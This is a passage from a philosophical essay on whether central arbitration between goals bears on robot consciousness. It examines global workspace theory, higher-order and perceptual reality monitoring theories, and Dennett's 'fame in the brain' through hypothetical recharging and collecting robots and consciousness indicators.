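Klein and Barron think it unlikely that a room-cleaning robot has a phenomenal interface, even if someone can describe its movements in similar terms. AE-1 is easier to satisfy, and the robots described earlier can be checked against it.

A subsumption robot with fixed wiring, such as Allen, does not meet the learning requirement. Brooks chose its priorities and timers, so his knowledge explains why it swerves around a box, just as an engineer's knowledge explains the thermostat's behavior. Allen may partly meet the requirement about competing goals. Its path bends more sharply when a box is closer, and a designer could add a layer that takes over when the battery is low, but the order of priority would stay the same whatever the robot needed.

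| System | Learns from feedback | Responds flexibly to competing goals | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | No | Partly | Distributed |
| Maes and Brooks's walking robot | Yes | No, it has one goal | Distributed |
| Sheffield foraging robot | No, its designers set the weights | Yes, through hunger and fear | Central |
| Program with hunger and fatigue | Yes | Yes | Central |

The Sheffield robot has a central arbiter but, like Allen, fails the learning part of AE-1. Maes and Brooks's robot, which had no central arbiter, learned when to lift its legs. An engineer could try to combine their local learning rules with the artificial hormones of Brooks's later robot Attila, so that each behaviour learned when it relieved a need and became more active as that need grew. If this worked, the robot would meet all of AE-1 without a central arbiter.

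## Does workspace theory imply that only central arbitration counts?

A robot that weighed its needs without a central arbiter might satisfy AE-1, but a workspace theorist could still deny that it was conscious, because it broadcast nothing. From there it is a short step to the view that only robots with a central arbiter are candidates. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A content is conscious only if the system broadcasts it globally.
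2. A subsumption robot settles conflicts between its goals by local suppression, without broadcasting any content.
3. So a subsumption robot settles its conflicts unconsciously.
4. So only conflicts settled by a central arbiter can count as evidence of consciousness.

The first premise is half of workspace theory. It assumes that the theory explains experience as well as access, which some people doubt. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports proponents' reply that global availability is central to what people mean by conscious experience. The second premise is true of Allen and Herbert as Brooks's laboratory built them. Step 3 follows from the two premises if "unconsciously" means only that none of the contents involved in the conflict is conscious.

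Step 4 does not follow without the further premise that no system with distributed arbitration broadcasts its contents, and that premise is false. An engineer could give Allen a shared memory without changing any of its suppression junctions. The first two premises exclude any system that arbitrates without broadcasting, including some systems with a central arbiter. The Sheffield robot, for example, has a central arbiter but broadcasts nothing.

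Step 4 makes a second mistake by inferring what a conflict is evidence of from how the robot settles it. An unconscious process can be evidence of consciousness. For example, people are unaware of most of the muscle commands that move their tongues, yet speech is good evidence that the speaker is conscious.

### The four robots

Butlin and colleagues divide workspace theory into four indicators, each more demanding than the last. GWT-1 requires several specialised systems, or modules, that can work in parallel. GWT-2 adds a workspace with less capacity than the modules combined, and an attention mechanism that selects what enters it.

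A system could meet both conditions even if information flowed only one way, from the sensors through the workspace to the motors. GWT-3 therefore requires the workspace to make its contents available to all modules, including those that process sensory input. If "charger to the left" is in the robot's workspace, the camera module must be able to receive it and, for instance, search the left side of the image more closely.

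GWT-4 requires selection to depend on the state of the system as well as on new input, so that the system can use the workspace to query one module after another. If the workspace contains "charger to the left", the battery monitor might supply an estimate of the remaining range, which might then prompt the mapping module to search for a short route.

Suppose an engineer builds four versions of the robot, one for each combination of arbitration and broadcast. In the versions with broadcast, the workspace holds one item that every module can read, and that item affects what enters next.

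| Version of the robot | GWT-1 | GWT-2 | GWT-3 | GWT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed arbitration, no broadcast | Yes | No | No | No |
| Central arbitration, no broadcast | Yes | No | No | No |
| Distributed arbitration, broadcast | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Central arbitration, broadcast | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

By the standards of workspace theory, the robot in the second row is no better a candidate for consciousness than Allen, because its central switch passes on no content. This is so even though the switch is a bottleneck and its selections depend on the robot's state, since hunger raises the bid for collecting.

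Broadcast alone would not be enough for full marks in the last two rows. A shared memory large enough to hold everything the modules produce has no bottleneck, so it fails GWT-2.

The significance of a full row of marks depends on how far the theory extends beyond people. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes two readings that the philosopher Jonathan Birch has distinguished. On the cautious reading, a global broadcast network is sufficient for consciousness in healthy adults, which doesn't settle whether any of the four robots is conscious. On the ambitious reading, modules that compete for access to a workspace capable of global broadcast could be evidence of consciousness in other systems too. Neither reading includes an arbiter for actions. The paper also notes that two peripheral neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace would meet the theory's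 functional criteria. Anyone who finds it absurd to call that system conscious has reason to hesitate before calling the robots in the last two rows conscious.

### Local contests with a broadcast winner

The robot with distributed arbitration and broadcast is a problem for the view that a central arbiter matters. In the earlier example of mutually inhibiting behaviours, recharging, with a salience of 0.7, shuts down collecting, with 0.6. If recharging then posts "charger to the left" in the workspace, the camera, the map, the planner and the report module can all use it, although no component compared the two goals. Workspace theory gives no reason to treat this content differently from the same content in a robot whose central arbiter had picked recharging.

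The neuronal version of workspace theory relies on a local contest to feed the workspace. In *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, Dehaene and Changeux (2005) simulated columns of neurons at four levels, with two representations at each level. In a single column, activity lasted little longer than the stimulus. Once long-distance connections linked the columns into a workspace, an identical stimulus could set off activity that reverberated for much longer, if the stimulus exceeded a critical duration.

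According to the review *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, the pattern that ignites also inhibits its rivals, which prevents several ignitions at once. Another review, *Global workspace model of consciousness and its electromagnetic correlates*, describes a related model by Maia and Cleeremans. In it, strong and sustained firing makes a representation more likely to join the winning coalition of neurons, whose other members then excite its neurons further. Neither account includes a separate component that collects bids and announces a winner. A theorist who disqualified the robot because its contests are local would also have to disqualify the human brain as these models describe it.

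These are contests between contents, however, and the brain might still choose its actions centrally, perhaps through the basal ganglia. On workspace theory, a goal may be conscious even if the process of choosing it is not. When the robot broadcasts "charger to the left", the goal is available throughout the system, but the comparison of 0.7 with 0.6 is not. The same would be true with a central arbiter, because it too would compare the numbers outside the workspace, and only the result would be broadcast.

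For more of the choice to be conscious, the workspace would have to carry more of the conflict.

| What the robot broadcasts | What could be conscious, on workspace theory |
|---|---|
| "Charger to the left", after the wheels have turned | The goal, but too late to affect this choice |
| "Charger to the left", before the wheels turn | The goal, while other modules can still oppose it |
| "Charger to the left", then "sample to the right", then "not enough power for both" | Both goals and a reason for preferring one |

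An engineer could build any of these with either central or distributed arbitration. In the last one, the robot deliberates in the workspace, but two behaviours inhibiting each other could still settle the final decision.

In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, Eric Schwitzgebel suggests that the goal of impressing one's colleagues might shape almost everything about a talk without being in the speaker's experience from moment to moment. If so, wide influence is not enough to make a goal conscious. A workspace theorist could add that conscious contents must also be available to introspection. Schwitzgebel replies that unless the contents people can introspect very closely match those available to other processes, the theorist must either accept many conscious processes that people cannot introspect or define the workspace by introspection, which amounts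 to adopting a higher-order theory.

### Is the workspace itself an arbiter?

A defender of central arbitration can answer that the workspace already provides it. In a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) described a system in which only one coalition of processors sends its outputs to the workspace at any moment. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* gives a reason for such a limit: coherent interaction with the environment requires serial output, so something has to select the most relevant information and prevent interference. If every content has to pass through one narrow stage, that stage looks very much like a component that receives all the bids and grants one.

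The workspace does arbitrate, but over access to broadcast rather than control of the robot's wheels. In binocular rivalry, an experimenter shows a house to one eye and a face to the other, and the person's experience switches back and forth between them. The two images compete for consciousness even though no action depends on the result. Conversely, a reflex can stop the robot's wheels before any information about the obstacle enters the workspace. If serial output is what matters, a motor module that carries out one command at a time will provide it.

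The size of the workspace matters too. A workspace with room for two items can hold both "recharge" and "collect" without resolving the conflict between them. Butlin and colleagues require only that the workspace have less capacity than all the modules combined, so it could still be large.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, doubt that the workspace has to be small. If someone's working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand, they argue, that person would still be conscious, and of vastly more. They still hold that consciousness requires competition through a bottleneck. But in the artificial agent they propose, the bottleneck lets through fifty representations at a time, and forty of these are beliefs, desires or plans, so two conflicting goals could easily be among them.

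In Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's design, the agent's workspace chooses its actions, but their general conditions for consciousness do not mention choosing an action. The closest condition requires the workspace to manipulate its contents in ways that make them more coherent, both at a given moment and over time. A robot can coherently want both to recharge and to collect, but a plan to do both at once is incoherent, and a robot that changed its plan every second would fail the requirement over time. So the workspace may have to settle conflicts between plans, which it could do by letting incompatible plans inhibit each other.

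### Goals that steer attention

GWT-4 seems to give the centralist more support, because it lets the current goal influence what enters the workspace next. Butlin and colleagues give the example of planning a dinner party, which might involve looking in the fridge, recalling past meals and imagining how the guests will get on. The workspace holds the goal throughout and passes queries and answers between modules.

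The robot has to do something similar to recharge. It must find the charger, estimate its range and look for a route, and if collecting takes over after the second step, the work is wasted. GWT-4 therefore requires arbitration to maintain a goal for several cycles, and a robot that keeps switching between goals would not meet this requirement. But mutual inhibition can also make a goal persist, and in the earlier example it made one persist for too long.

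The steering can also be local. Suppose the battery monitor normally bids 0.4 to enter the workspace and the sample detector bids 0.5. When the battery monitor receives "charger to the left", it adds 0.2 to its own bid and wins, without any central component having to determine that the battery is relevant. Butlin and colleagues point out that global broadcast makes this kind of selection easy to build because the modules already receive the workspace's contents, though the whole system would need suitable training to make its queries in a useful order.

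The centralist's best reply draws on Dehaene and Naccache (2001), who argue in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* that some tasks require consciousness, including keeping information in mind for a long time, combining mental operations in new ways and spontaneously generating intentional behaviour. If they are right, a robot needs something in its workspace when it intentionally changes goals.

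Butlin and colleagues add that the theory does not explicitly require agency, but can explain access consciousness only in a rational agent, because access means availability for the rational control of action. In a robot whose workspace has no connection to its wheels, "charger to the left" might reach the map and the planner while fixed reflexes do all the driving. This robot would be a poor example of what the theory describes.

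So broadcast contents must be able to affect what the robot does. This requirement constrains the inputs to arbitration, and a local contest can satisfy it. If receiving "charger to the left" raises the salience of recharging from 0.5 to 0.7, recharging can now beat collecting, which has a salience of 0.6. The broadcast has then changed the robot's choice without an arbiter.

### Central arbitration as a clue

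None of these replies shows that central arbitration is necessary for consciousness. Central arbitration could still be evidence of a workspace if the two tend to occur together.

Finding a central arbiter is evidence of a workspace only if arbiters are more common in systems with a workspace than in systems without one. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 100 kinds of system have a workspace, and that 8 of those 10 also have a central arbiter. If only 18 of the other 90 have an arbiter, then 8 of the 26 kinds with an arbiter have a workspace. Finding an arbiter then raises the probability of a workspace from 10 to 31 per cent, and finding none lowers it to about 3 per cent. But if 72 of the other 90 have an arbiter, the probability stays at 10 per cent whether or not the investigator finds one.

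Nobody has counted real systems in this way. In animals, there is some reason to expect a correlation, since long connections use more resources, which favours shared hubs for both jobs. The correlation is probably weaker in machines, because an engineer can easily add an arbiter to a robot that has no use for a workspace. If an investigator can trace whether "charger to the left" reaches the other modules, then on workspace theory the presence of an arbiter adds almost no further evidence.

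### Entering the workspace and being used

It is less clear what exactly the investigator should trace. Butlin and colleagues distinguish two stages of broadcast, the selection of a content for the workspace and its uptake by the modules that receive it, and they leave open which one makes the content conscious. (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use "uptake" for entry into the workspace, which is close to the opposite.)

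Suppose "charger to the left" is selected for the workspace, but the map and the planner are busy and only the report module uses it. The content is conscious as soon as it enters if selection is what counts, but it may not be conscious at all if uptake is what counts. Baars's version of the theory is closer to the uptake view. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain, he held that a content stays in the workspace only if the processors that receive it send positive feedback. He wanted to account for how familiar information fades from consciousness, and a message that gives its receivers nothing new would get no positive feedback.

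If selection is enough, how behaviours compete for control of the wheels doesn't affect which contents are conscious. If uptake matters, it could, because the competing behaviours are among the modules that might use the content. A robot whose recharging and collecting behaviours both respond to "charger to the left" would be a better candidate for consciousness of that content than one whose behaviours ignore it. This would hold whether the behaviours then inhibited each other or sent bids to an arbiter.

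A diagram with an arrow from the workspace to every module does not show that the modules use what they receive. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) notes that researchers usually evaluate trained workspace models by their performance, by removing the broadcast channel, or by testing whether what they learned transfers to other tasks. These tests can show that a model depends on the channel, but not what the channel carries. The paper reports that one trained workspace model made almost no use of its broadcast. It also cites earlier work on agents that learn to communicate, where a speaker's messages can score as informative on standard measures even though they barely change what the listener does.

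A more direct test for the robot would be to replace "charger to the left" with "charger to the right" in the workspace while leaving the camera image unchanged. If the steering, the map and the report all change to match, they are using the broadcast. If only the report changes, the robot has a very limited workspace, even if its design diagram shows the broadcast reaching all three.

### How global is global?

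In *Theories of consciousness*, Seth and Bayne (2022) ask what makes a workspace "global". It might be the number and type of systems that receive its contents, the kind of broadcasting, or both. They argue that until this is settled, nobody can say what the theory predicts about infants, people with brain damage, other animals or AI.

GWT-3 requires all modules to have access. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this is too strict. They imagine adding a module to a conscious system that can send information to the workspace but cannot receive any. It seems implausible that this addition would make the system unconscious, so they require broadcast only to "sufficiently many" modules. But the same argument applies to each further module. If an engineer adds 90 such modules to a robot with ten ordinary ones, its broadcasts reach only a tenth of its modules, yet it seems implausible that any single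 addition made it unconscious.

Peter Carruthers accepts a version of workspace theory and concludes that, for many creatures, the question of whether they are conscious has no answer. In a review of Carruthers's book *Human and Animal Minds*, Simon summarises him as holding that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals are phenomenally conscious. Carruthers argues in *The Negative Semantic Argument* that people form their concepts of experience from their own case, and that nothing in those concepts determines what to say about a creature whose states are only more or less like theirs. Someone could stipulate how much resemblance to the human broadcasting network is enough, but that would only settle how to use the word "conscious".

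Birch disagrees in *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness*, accusing Carruthers of a double standard. People ordinarily assume that consciousness doesn't come in degrees and that there is always a fact about whether it is present. Carruthers treats the first assumption as immune to future science but expects people to give up the second. Birch also takes seriously the possibility that consciousness depends on a core broadcast mechanism that a creature either has or lacks.

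On Carruthers's view, adding a central arbiter to the robot might make it slightly more like a human being but would not settle whether it was conscious. Birch's possibility is more promising for the centralist, because if there is a core mechanism, researchers might discover that a central arbiter is part of it. Nothing in the models of ignition described above suggests this so far.

### Two workspaces in one robot

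A robot might also have several workspaces, none connected to every module. Butlin and colleagues raise this possibility and say it is hard to interpret. For example, one workspace for driving might link the camera, the map and the steering, while another for handling objects links the camera, the arm and the gripper. The first holds "charger to the left" and the second holds "sample within reach". The robot cannot drive away and pick up the sample at the same time, so the two workspaces inhibit each other through a link that carries only a scalar signal.

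If a content must reach every module to be conscious, neither of the robot's two conflicting goals is conscious. If it need only reach several, both goals could be conscious, but the robot would be unaware of the conflict because neither workspace contains both. Sending the goals' saliences to a central arbiter would settle the conflict in one place, but the robot would still be unaware of it. That would change if a connection carried the goals themselves from one workspace to the other, even if the robot still settled its conflicts by mutual inhibition.

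Octopuses may be a similar case in nature. Schwitzgebel notes that their neural processing is spread through their bodies and often runs independently, without reliably converging on a shared centre. He asks what to say about an animal or AI system that could report on some processes that were poorly integrated with the rest. Someone who already accepts workspace theory can conclude that those processes are unconscious. For anyone else, he argues, it is hard to imagine what evidence could establish this in the near future. Even a perfect correlation between consciousness and a workspace in humans, or in all vertebrates, would not show that the same rule holds for minds built differently.

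## What do higher-order theories require of the system that chooses?

According to workspace theory, the representation "charger to the left" could be conscious if it reaches enough of the robot's modules. Higher-order theorists think it could reach all of them and still be unconscious. For it to be conscious, the robot would also have to be aware of its own state, representing that it sees the charger as well as where the charger is. These theorists disagree about what this awareness contributes to action, and so about whether it matters how the robot chooses between recharging and collecting.

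### Awareness of one's own states

A first-order representation is about the world, as when someone sees a red apple. A higher-order representation is about another representation, as when that person believes she is seeing a red apple. The robot's battery reading is first-order even though it is about the robot itself, because charge is a physical state that doesn't represent anything. A representation with the content "I am seeing a charger" is higher-order.

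Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, start from the transitivity principle, which holds that a mental state is conscious only if the person is in some way aware of being in it. If someone claimed to be in pain but wholly unaware of it, most people would not call the pain conscious. The next step in the argument is that being aware of something involves representing it, so a conscious state requires a representation of that state. Butlin and colleagues point out that "aware" must have the same meaning in both steps. That meaning must be weak enough to apply to every conscious state, yet strong enough to require a higher-order representation.

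Being aware of a mental state doesn't always make it conscious. A man might believe he is jealous because a friend told him so, without the jealousy becoming conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal therefore require the awareness to seem direct to the person, so it can't rest on an inference that he notices.

David Rosenthal's version, higher-order thought theory, holds that this awareness is a thought, roughly "I am seeing a charger". The thought would need a further thought about it to be conscious, but it is usually unconscious, so the theory does not require an endless series of thoughts.

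A higher-order thought can be wrong about the state it represents. If a woman's visual system registers green but she represents herself as seeing red, Weisberg and Rosenthal hold that her experience would be of red. They accept the same result even if she is in no visual state at all. Critics object that the supposedly conscious state would then not exist.

If the theory is right, the robot could represent itself as wanting the sample while the drive to recharge controls its wheels. The robot would then be conscious of a desire that was not moving it. This could happen with either kind of arbitration.

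### Why Rosenthal gives consciousness little part in choosing

Rosenthal (2008) argues in *Consciousness and its function* that consciousness adds no significant benefit to thoughts, desires and intentions. For example, a desire for food can send someone to the kitchen whether or not it is conscious. He leaves perception aside.

The philosopher David Armstrong argued that a mind can adjust its thinking to its purposes only if it is aware of its current states. Rosenthal replies that thoughts and desires already affect one another in ways that fit their contents. If a robot believes that its battery is low and wants to keep moving, those two states can produce a desire to recharge without a third state that represents them.

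He extends this to conflicts between incompatible desires, where the desires with stronger causal ties to the system's other first-order states win. This is very close to distributed arbitration. When recharging at 0.7 shuts down collecting at 0.6 through mutual inhibition, the conflict ends without anything in the robot representing either goal as its own.

A central arbiter receives information about the robot's own goals, but on Rosenthal's account this isn't enough to make the robot's desires conscious. A state can register that two desires conflict without representing that "I" have either of them, and only representing that "I" have a desire would make it conscious. The arbiter's values of 0.7 and 0.6 contain even less information than a state that registers the conflict.

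Rosenthal also draws on experiments by Benjamin Libet and Patrick Haggard, in which the brain activity that starts a simple movement began before people were aware of deciding to move. He interprets this to mean that the decision occurs, starts the movement and only then becomes conscious. If so, awareness of the decision comes too late to influence the choice. But the experiments studied movements such as lifting a finger, so they are weak evidence about choices between goals that people consider for several minutes.

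Rosenthal says the effects of consciousness are too small and varied to bring a reliable benefit. He suggests that people became conscious of their desires as a by-product of language. They first explained what others said and did by attributing thoughts and desires to them, then explained themselves the same way until it became automatic. On this account, a dog can want food and consciously smell it but probably does not consciously want it. The robot would need a concept of wanting before any of its goals could be conscious, and no method of arbitration provides that concept.

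### Equal accuracy, different reports

If consciousness adds little to performance, people should sometimes do equally well on a task while differing in what they are aware of. Lau and Passingham (2006) tried to create such a case in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*. They briefly showed people a square or a diamond, then a second figure that masked its outline. People chose which shape had appeared, then indicated whether they had seen it or guessed.

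According to the extracts in *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (Bownds, 2006), accuracy was very similar whether the mask came 33 or 100 milliseconds after the shape, but people more often said they had guessed when the delay was shorter. Brain scans showed more activity at the longer delay in only one area, the middle of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

Higher-order theorists use this result against workspace theory. They argue that if a conscious content is available to many processes, more consciousness should bring better performance. In *Empirical Support for Higher-order Theories of Conscious Awareness*, Lau and Rosenthal (2011) consider the possible reply that two parallel channels might both contribute to accuracy while only one contributes to awareness, so a shift between them could change the reports without changing accuracy. They prefer a hierarchy, in which one process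 identifies the shape and a later one judges whether the signal was reliable, and cite a modelling study in which the hierarchy fitted the data better.

A workspace theorist could also object that telling a square from a diamond is only one task. Wider broadcast might have helped people remember the shape or use it in planning without making them better at telling the two apart.

*Absolute and relative blindsight*, by Balsdon and Azzopardi, raises a more basic doubt about the result. When they repeated the experiment, the difference vanished once they measured performance in a way that response bias could not affect. They conclude that people had varied in how they used the answers, with no separate difference in awareness. FORRT's database entry for *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness* lists a successful replication by Maniscalco and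 Lau in 2016. The pattern of answers may therefore be repeatable, but its meaning is still disputed.

If Lau and Passingham were right, a system's good choices would be weak evidence that it is conscious. For example, two robots could find the charger equally often even if only one represented itself as seeing it. However, the experiment is not direct evidence about arbitration, because the participants had no competing goals.

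### A monitor between perception and belief

Hakwan Lau's own theory, perceptual reality monitoring, gives consciousness a larger role. It starts from the fact that neurons fire for many reasons. Cells that normally respond to faces may fire at random, or because someone remembers or expects a face. Michel argues in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory* that the brain needs a mechanism to stop such signals from having the same effects as real perception.

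A robot that rehearses its actions has the same problem. If Shanahan's robot mistook a predicted "charger to the left" for a seen one, it might drive towards a charger it had only imagined.

The monitor can combine several cues, including how far a signal stands out from the usual noise and whether it changes with the system's intentions. Its output contains a pointer, an address that refers to stored information without copying it. Suppose the robot stores "charger to the left" at address 101. The monitor might output "101 reflects the world right now" or "101 is internally generated". If the system that forms beliefs receives the first message, it looks up the address and tends to form a belief from what is stored there. Michel holds that the perception is then conscious. If the monitor never picks up the signal, the perception remains unconscious, though it may still influence behaviour.

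Some evidence suggests that people have a monitor of this kind. Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, discuss an experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues on how people decide whether they are seeing or imagining something. The decision depended on signals in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area, and higher brain regions monitored those signals. The result supports the mechanism but does not establish that the mechanism makes perceptions conscious.

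Weisberg and Rosenthal doubt that a pointer is enough, because it does not fully represent the state it refers to and so may not make anyone aware of that state. They treat Lau's theory as related to higher-order theory, whereas Michel presents it as a version of that theory.

Butlin and colleagues derive two indicators from what the monitor does. HOT-1 requires perception modules that are noisy or that can generate content from within, as in imagination. Without noise or internally generated content, a monitor would have little to sort. HOT-2 requires the monitoring itself, which is a narrower form of the self-monitoring that Dehaene, Lau and Kouider call C2. A robot could meet both requirements without using the results of the monitoring.

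### From assertoric force to HOT-3

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Measuring the lines does not make them look equal. Supporters of perceptual reality monitoring call this the "assertoric force" of experience, meaning that experience presents things as being a certain way and people find it hard not to believe what it presents.

HOT-3 follows from this idea. An engineer could make the monitor label a signal "real", but the label would mean nothing if the robot ignored it. The label counts as a judgement of reality because the robot as a whole tends to rely on signals with that label when it acts, so the robot must be an agent. The theory's supporters add that relying on a content means believing it, and that beliefs form a holistic system, in which any belief can in principle bear on any other or on any decision about how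 to act.

HOT-3 requires an agent guided by a general system for forming beliefs and selecting actions, with a strong disposition to update its beliefs in response to the monitor's output. In *Higher-order theories do just fine*, Michel and Lau use a similar condition to explain why a tiny two-stage network would not be conscious. Its monitor would have no "general belief-formation and rational decision-making system" to send its output to.

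The 2025 journal version of the indicator list says that HOT-3 entails AE-1, the agency indicator, which makes sense because both require agency. But AE-1 mentions competing goals only after the word "especially", so it doesn't require them, and a robot with a single goal could satisfy both indicators.

The step from reliance to belief is the easiest to dispute. A robot with a filter that stops it from fleeing sonar noise relies on some signals and ignores others, and it needs no general beliefs to do so. If such reliance were enough, many simple robots would meet the requirement. Supporters demand more because of a philosophical account of belief, which Lau and Passingham's experiment did not test.

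### Does "general" mean "central"?

Two versions of the robot could have the same reliability monitor. In one, the monitor sends its output to a single planner, which holds all the beliefs and chooses every goal. In the other, separate controllers for recharging, collecting and avoidance share one set of beliefs. Each controller can use or revise any belief, and the controllers settle conflicts by inhibiting one another.

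In each robot, the camera detects a charger to the left and the monitor marks the signal as reliable. Both robots turn left and hit a pane of glass. In the second robot, the avoidance controller records the glass. The collecting controller, which learned about reflections while searching for shiny samples, infers that the charger on the left is a reflection of one on the right. The recharging controller uses the revised belief to steer right. A belief acquired in pursuit of one goal has changed how the robot pursues another, as the holistic condition requires. The planner in the first robot can reach the same conclusion by itself.

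In both robots, the monitor may continue to mark the camera signal as reliable, because nothing is wrong with the camera. If it does, each robot knows about the reflection but is still disposed to believe that there is a charger to the left, much as people who know that two lines are equal can still see them as unequal. The planner cannot simply switch this disposition off, so the theory requires one influence on belief outside the planner's direct control.

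The shared beliefs bring information together, so a defender of central arbitration could call them a centre, but the choice between recharging and collecting isn't made there.

She might add that rational decisions require something that considers both goals at once. Suppose collecting will take ten minutes and the battery will last eight. A recharging controller with access to both facts can raise its own bid. If the designer hid the collecting time from it, the robot would fail HOT-3, because a relevant belief could not affect the decision. Giving the controller access to that fact would fix the problem without an arbiter.

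The word "rational" restricts how the contest can work. A robot that believes it is about to run out of power but cannot act on that belief is hardly making rational decisions. Overly strong mutual inhibition can trap a robot in this way, but so can a central selector that favours the current winner too heavily.

The subsumption robot Allen fails for a different reason. Its modules share no memory, so it has no general beliefs. An engineer could give Allen a monitor that filters out sonar noise, but the monitor's output would go only to the modules wired to it. If a higher layer classified an obstacle as a reflection, the lowest layer would still produce commands to retreat from it.

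The robot could keep its suppression junctions if every layer had access to a shared set of beliefs and those beliefs influenced when each layer sends its suppressing signals. Without that influence, a layer with fixed priority could block an action whatever the robot believed, and some beliefs could never affect some choices.

| Robot | Reliability monitor (HOT-2) | General beliefs guide action (HOT-3) | Arbitration |
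|---|---|---|---|
| Allen with a sonar filter | Arguably | No | Distributed |
| Sheffield robot with a similar filter | Arguably | No | Central |
| Robot with one planner | Yes | Yes | Central |
| Controllers with shared beliefs | Yes | Yes | Distributed |

According to perceptual reality monitoring theory, the last two robots are equally good candidates for being conscious of the charger, if they are otherwise alike. Michel describes a similar robot, with colour sensors and a general belief system, and calls it "as good as any other guess" at what a conscious machine would be like. Michel and Lau are more cautious, because a system that performed all these functions efficiently in real time might need hardware so brain-like that it would essentially be biological.

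Higher-order thought theory also treats the two robots alike, but neither qualifies yet, because "101 reflects the world right now" is not obviously a thought that "I am seeing a charger". An engineer would have to add thoughts of that kind, and could add them to either robot.

### Awareness estimates and models of attention

Stephen Fleming's higher-order state space theory requires less of the system that chooses. In this theory, awareness is a higher-order state in the brain's model of its own perceptual contents. The state signals the probability that perception represents a particular content. For example, the robot might estimate a probability of 0.9 that its visual system is representing a charger. Fleming mainly aims to explain how people come to report that they are or aren't aware of something, although he suggests that these higher-order states are also necessary for consciousness.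 A report module could use the estimate, but the theory doesn't specify how the robot then chooses a goal.

Attention schema theory, developed by Michael Graziano and colleagues, does require a form of control. It holds that the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, much as it models the body's position to help control movement. Someone consciously sees an apple if this model represents her as attending to the apple. Butlin and colleagues' indicator for the theory, AST-1, is a predictive model that represents the current state of attention and helps to control it.

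While looking for the charger, the robot might predict that a passer-by will draw its camera away, and so strengthen the charger's signal in advance. Sensory signals could still compete for attention by inhibiting one another, and the model would only favour one of them. AST-1 requires control only over attention, so recharging and collecting could compete for the wheels in either way.

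## Which theories of consciousness do without a central stage?

Workspace theory needs a stage, but not an arbiter to run it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for decades that the brain has no such stage, yet he came to endorse a version of workspace theory. Other theories depart further from workspace theory. Susan Hurley's is based on the loops that connect perception with action, Victor Lamme's on feedback within the senses, and Giulio Tononi's on physical cause and effect.

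### Dennett: fame without a stage

Dennett argued against what he called the Cartesian Theater, a place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner audience. Few scientists would say they believe in such a place, but asking exactly when a content becomes conscious can easily bring the idea back. Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne addressed that question in 1992.

On Dennett and Kinsbourne's multiple drafts model, the brain interprets its input in many places at different times and keeps revising the results, and there is no moment when a content enters consciousness. If a red spot flashes and a green spot flashes beside it a moment later, people report a single spot that moves across and turns green about halfway, even though the green spot had not yet flashed when the moving spot would have been there. The brain might delay the experience until the green spot arrives,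 then fill in the movement. Or people might experience two separate spots, and their memory might change before they can report it. Dennett and Kinsbourne hold that no fact decides between these explanations, because they differ only over when a content enters consciousness.

Dennett later described consciousness as "fame in the brain", writing in *Are we Explaining Consciousness Yet?* (2000) that it is more like fame than television. Television needs a special medium, but a person can become famous without going anywhere. Similarly, a content can stay in the part of the brain that detected it and become conscious by gaining influence over the rest. The comparison can't be literal, since being famous means being known to conscious minds, so Dennett prefers the word "clout". Processes compete for control of the body without a "King" to hand out power, and the one with the most clout dominates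 until a stronger one displaces it. A winner can also affect which contents are likely to win next, and Dennett thinks this is how a lasting executive forms, as a coalition rather than a place.

Dennett ties consciousness to the contest for control of the body more closely than workspace theory does, and he describes that contest as distributed.

It is less clear whether fame, in Dennett's sense, differs from broadcast. Dennett accepts the neuronal workspace model in outline, although Baars explicitly based workspace theory on a theatre, as *Destroying the zombic hunch* points out. In a later essay, Dennett replies that the workspace integrates information without converting it into a new format, and that no threshold determines when a content enters consciousness. Blum and Blum's machine has such a threshold, because a chunk becomes conscious at the clock tick when every processor receives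 it.

A content's fame also depends on its later effects. Dennett imagines a novelist called Jim who is about to appear on a magazine cover and on television when an earthquake destroys San Francisco, and for a month nobody can think about anything else. Jim doesn't become famous, although he had everything that normally makes a writer famous. Likewise, if the example robot broadcasts "charger to the left" and no module uses it, the content isn't famous. The content could also become famous without any shared memory if direct links carried it to the steering, the map and the report module and all of them acted on it.

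So Dennett's account does not exclude a layered robot for lacking an arbiter or a workspace. Allen is still a poor candidate because its modules share no memory, so a winning signal leaves little behind to affect later contests.

In the 1990s Dennett joined Brooks's team at MIT, which was building a humanoid robot called Cog. In *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot*, Dennett complained that people had argued only about whether conscious robots were "possible in principle". He mainly took from Brooks the method of building a whole robot, with a body and senses, and seeing what it could do. The team planned to give Cog speech, the ability to handle objects by sight, and ways of protecting itself. But Bryson, who worked on Cog from 1993 to 1995, reports in *The attentional spotlight* that the project never came near the test of Dennett's ideas that the team had hoped for.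 Cog is therefore not evidence for or against them.

In *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?*, Ned Block objects that Dennett's claims are either untrue or not new. Hardly anyone denies that some contents have more influence than others. The dispute is over whether having influence is the same as being experienced. Dennett compares his critics to naive Americans who accept that yen are worth only what they can buy but feel that a dollar has some further value of its own. The comparison shows how people could be mistaken about experience, but not that they are. Economists can explain everything money does without that further value, but Block disputes that influence explains everything about experience.

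### Hurley: layers that add up to an agent

Hurley made layers like Brooks's part of a general account of the mind. Brooks had rejected the sequence of sensing, planning and acting, which Hurley called the "classical sandwich", with cognition as the filling. In *The shared circuits model (SCM)*, she argues that layers can do significant parts of the work of central cognition, though she does not claim that they can do all of it.

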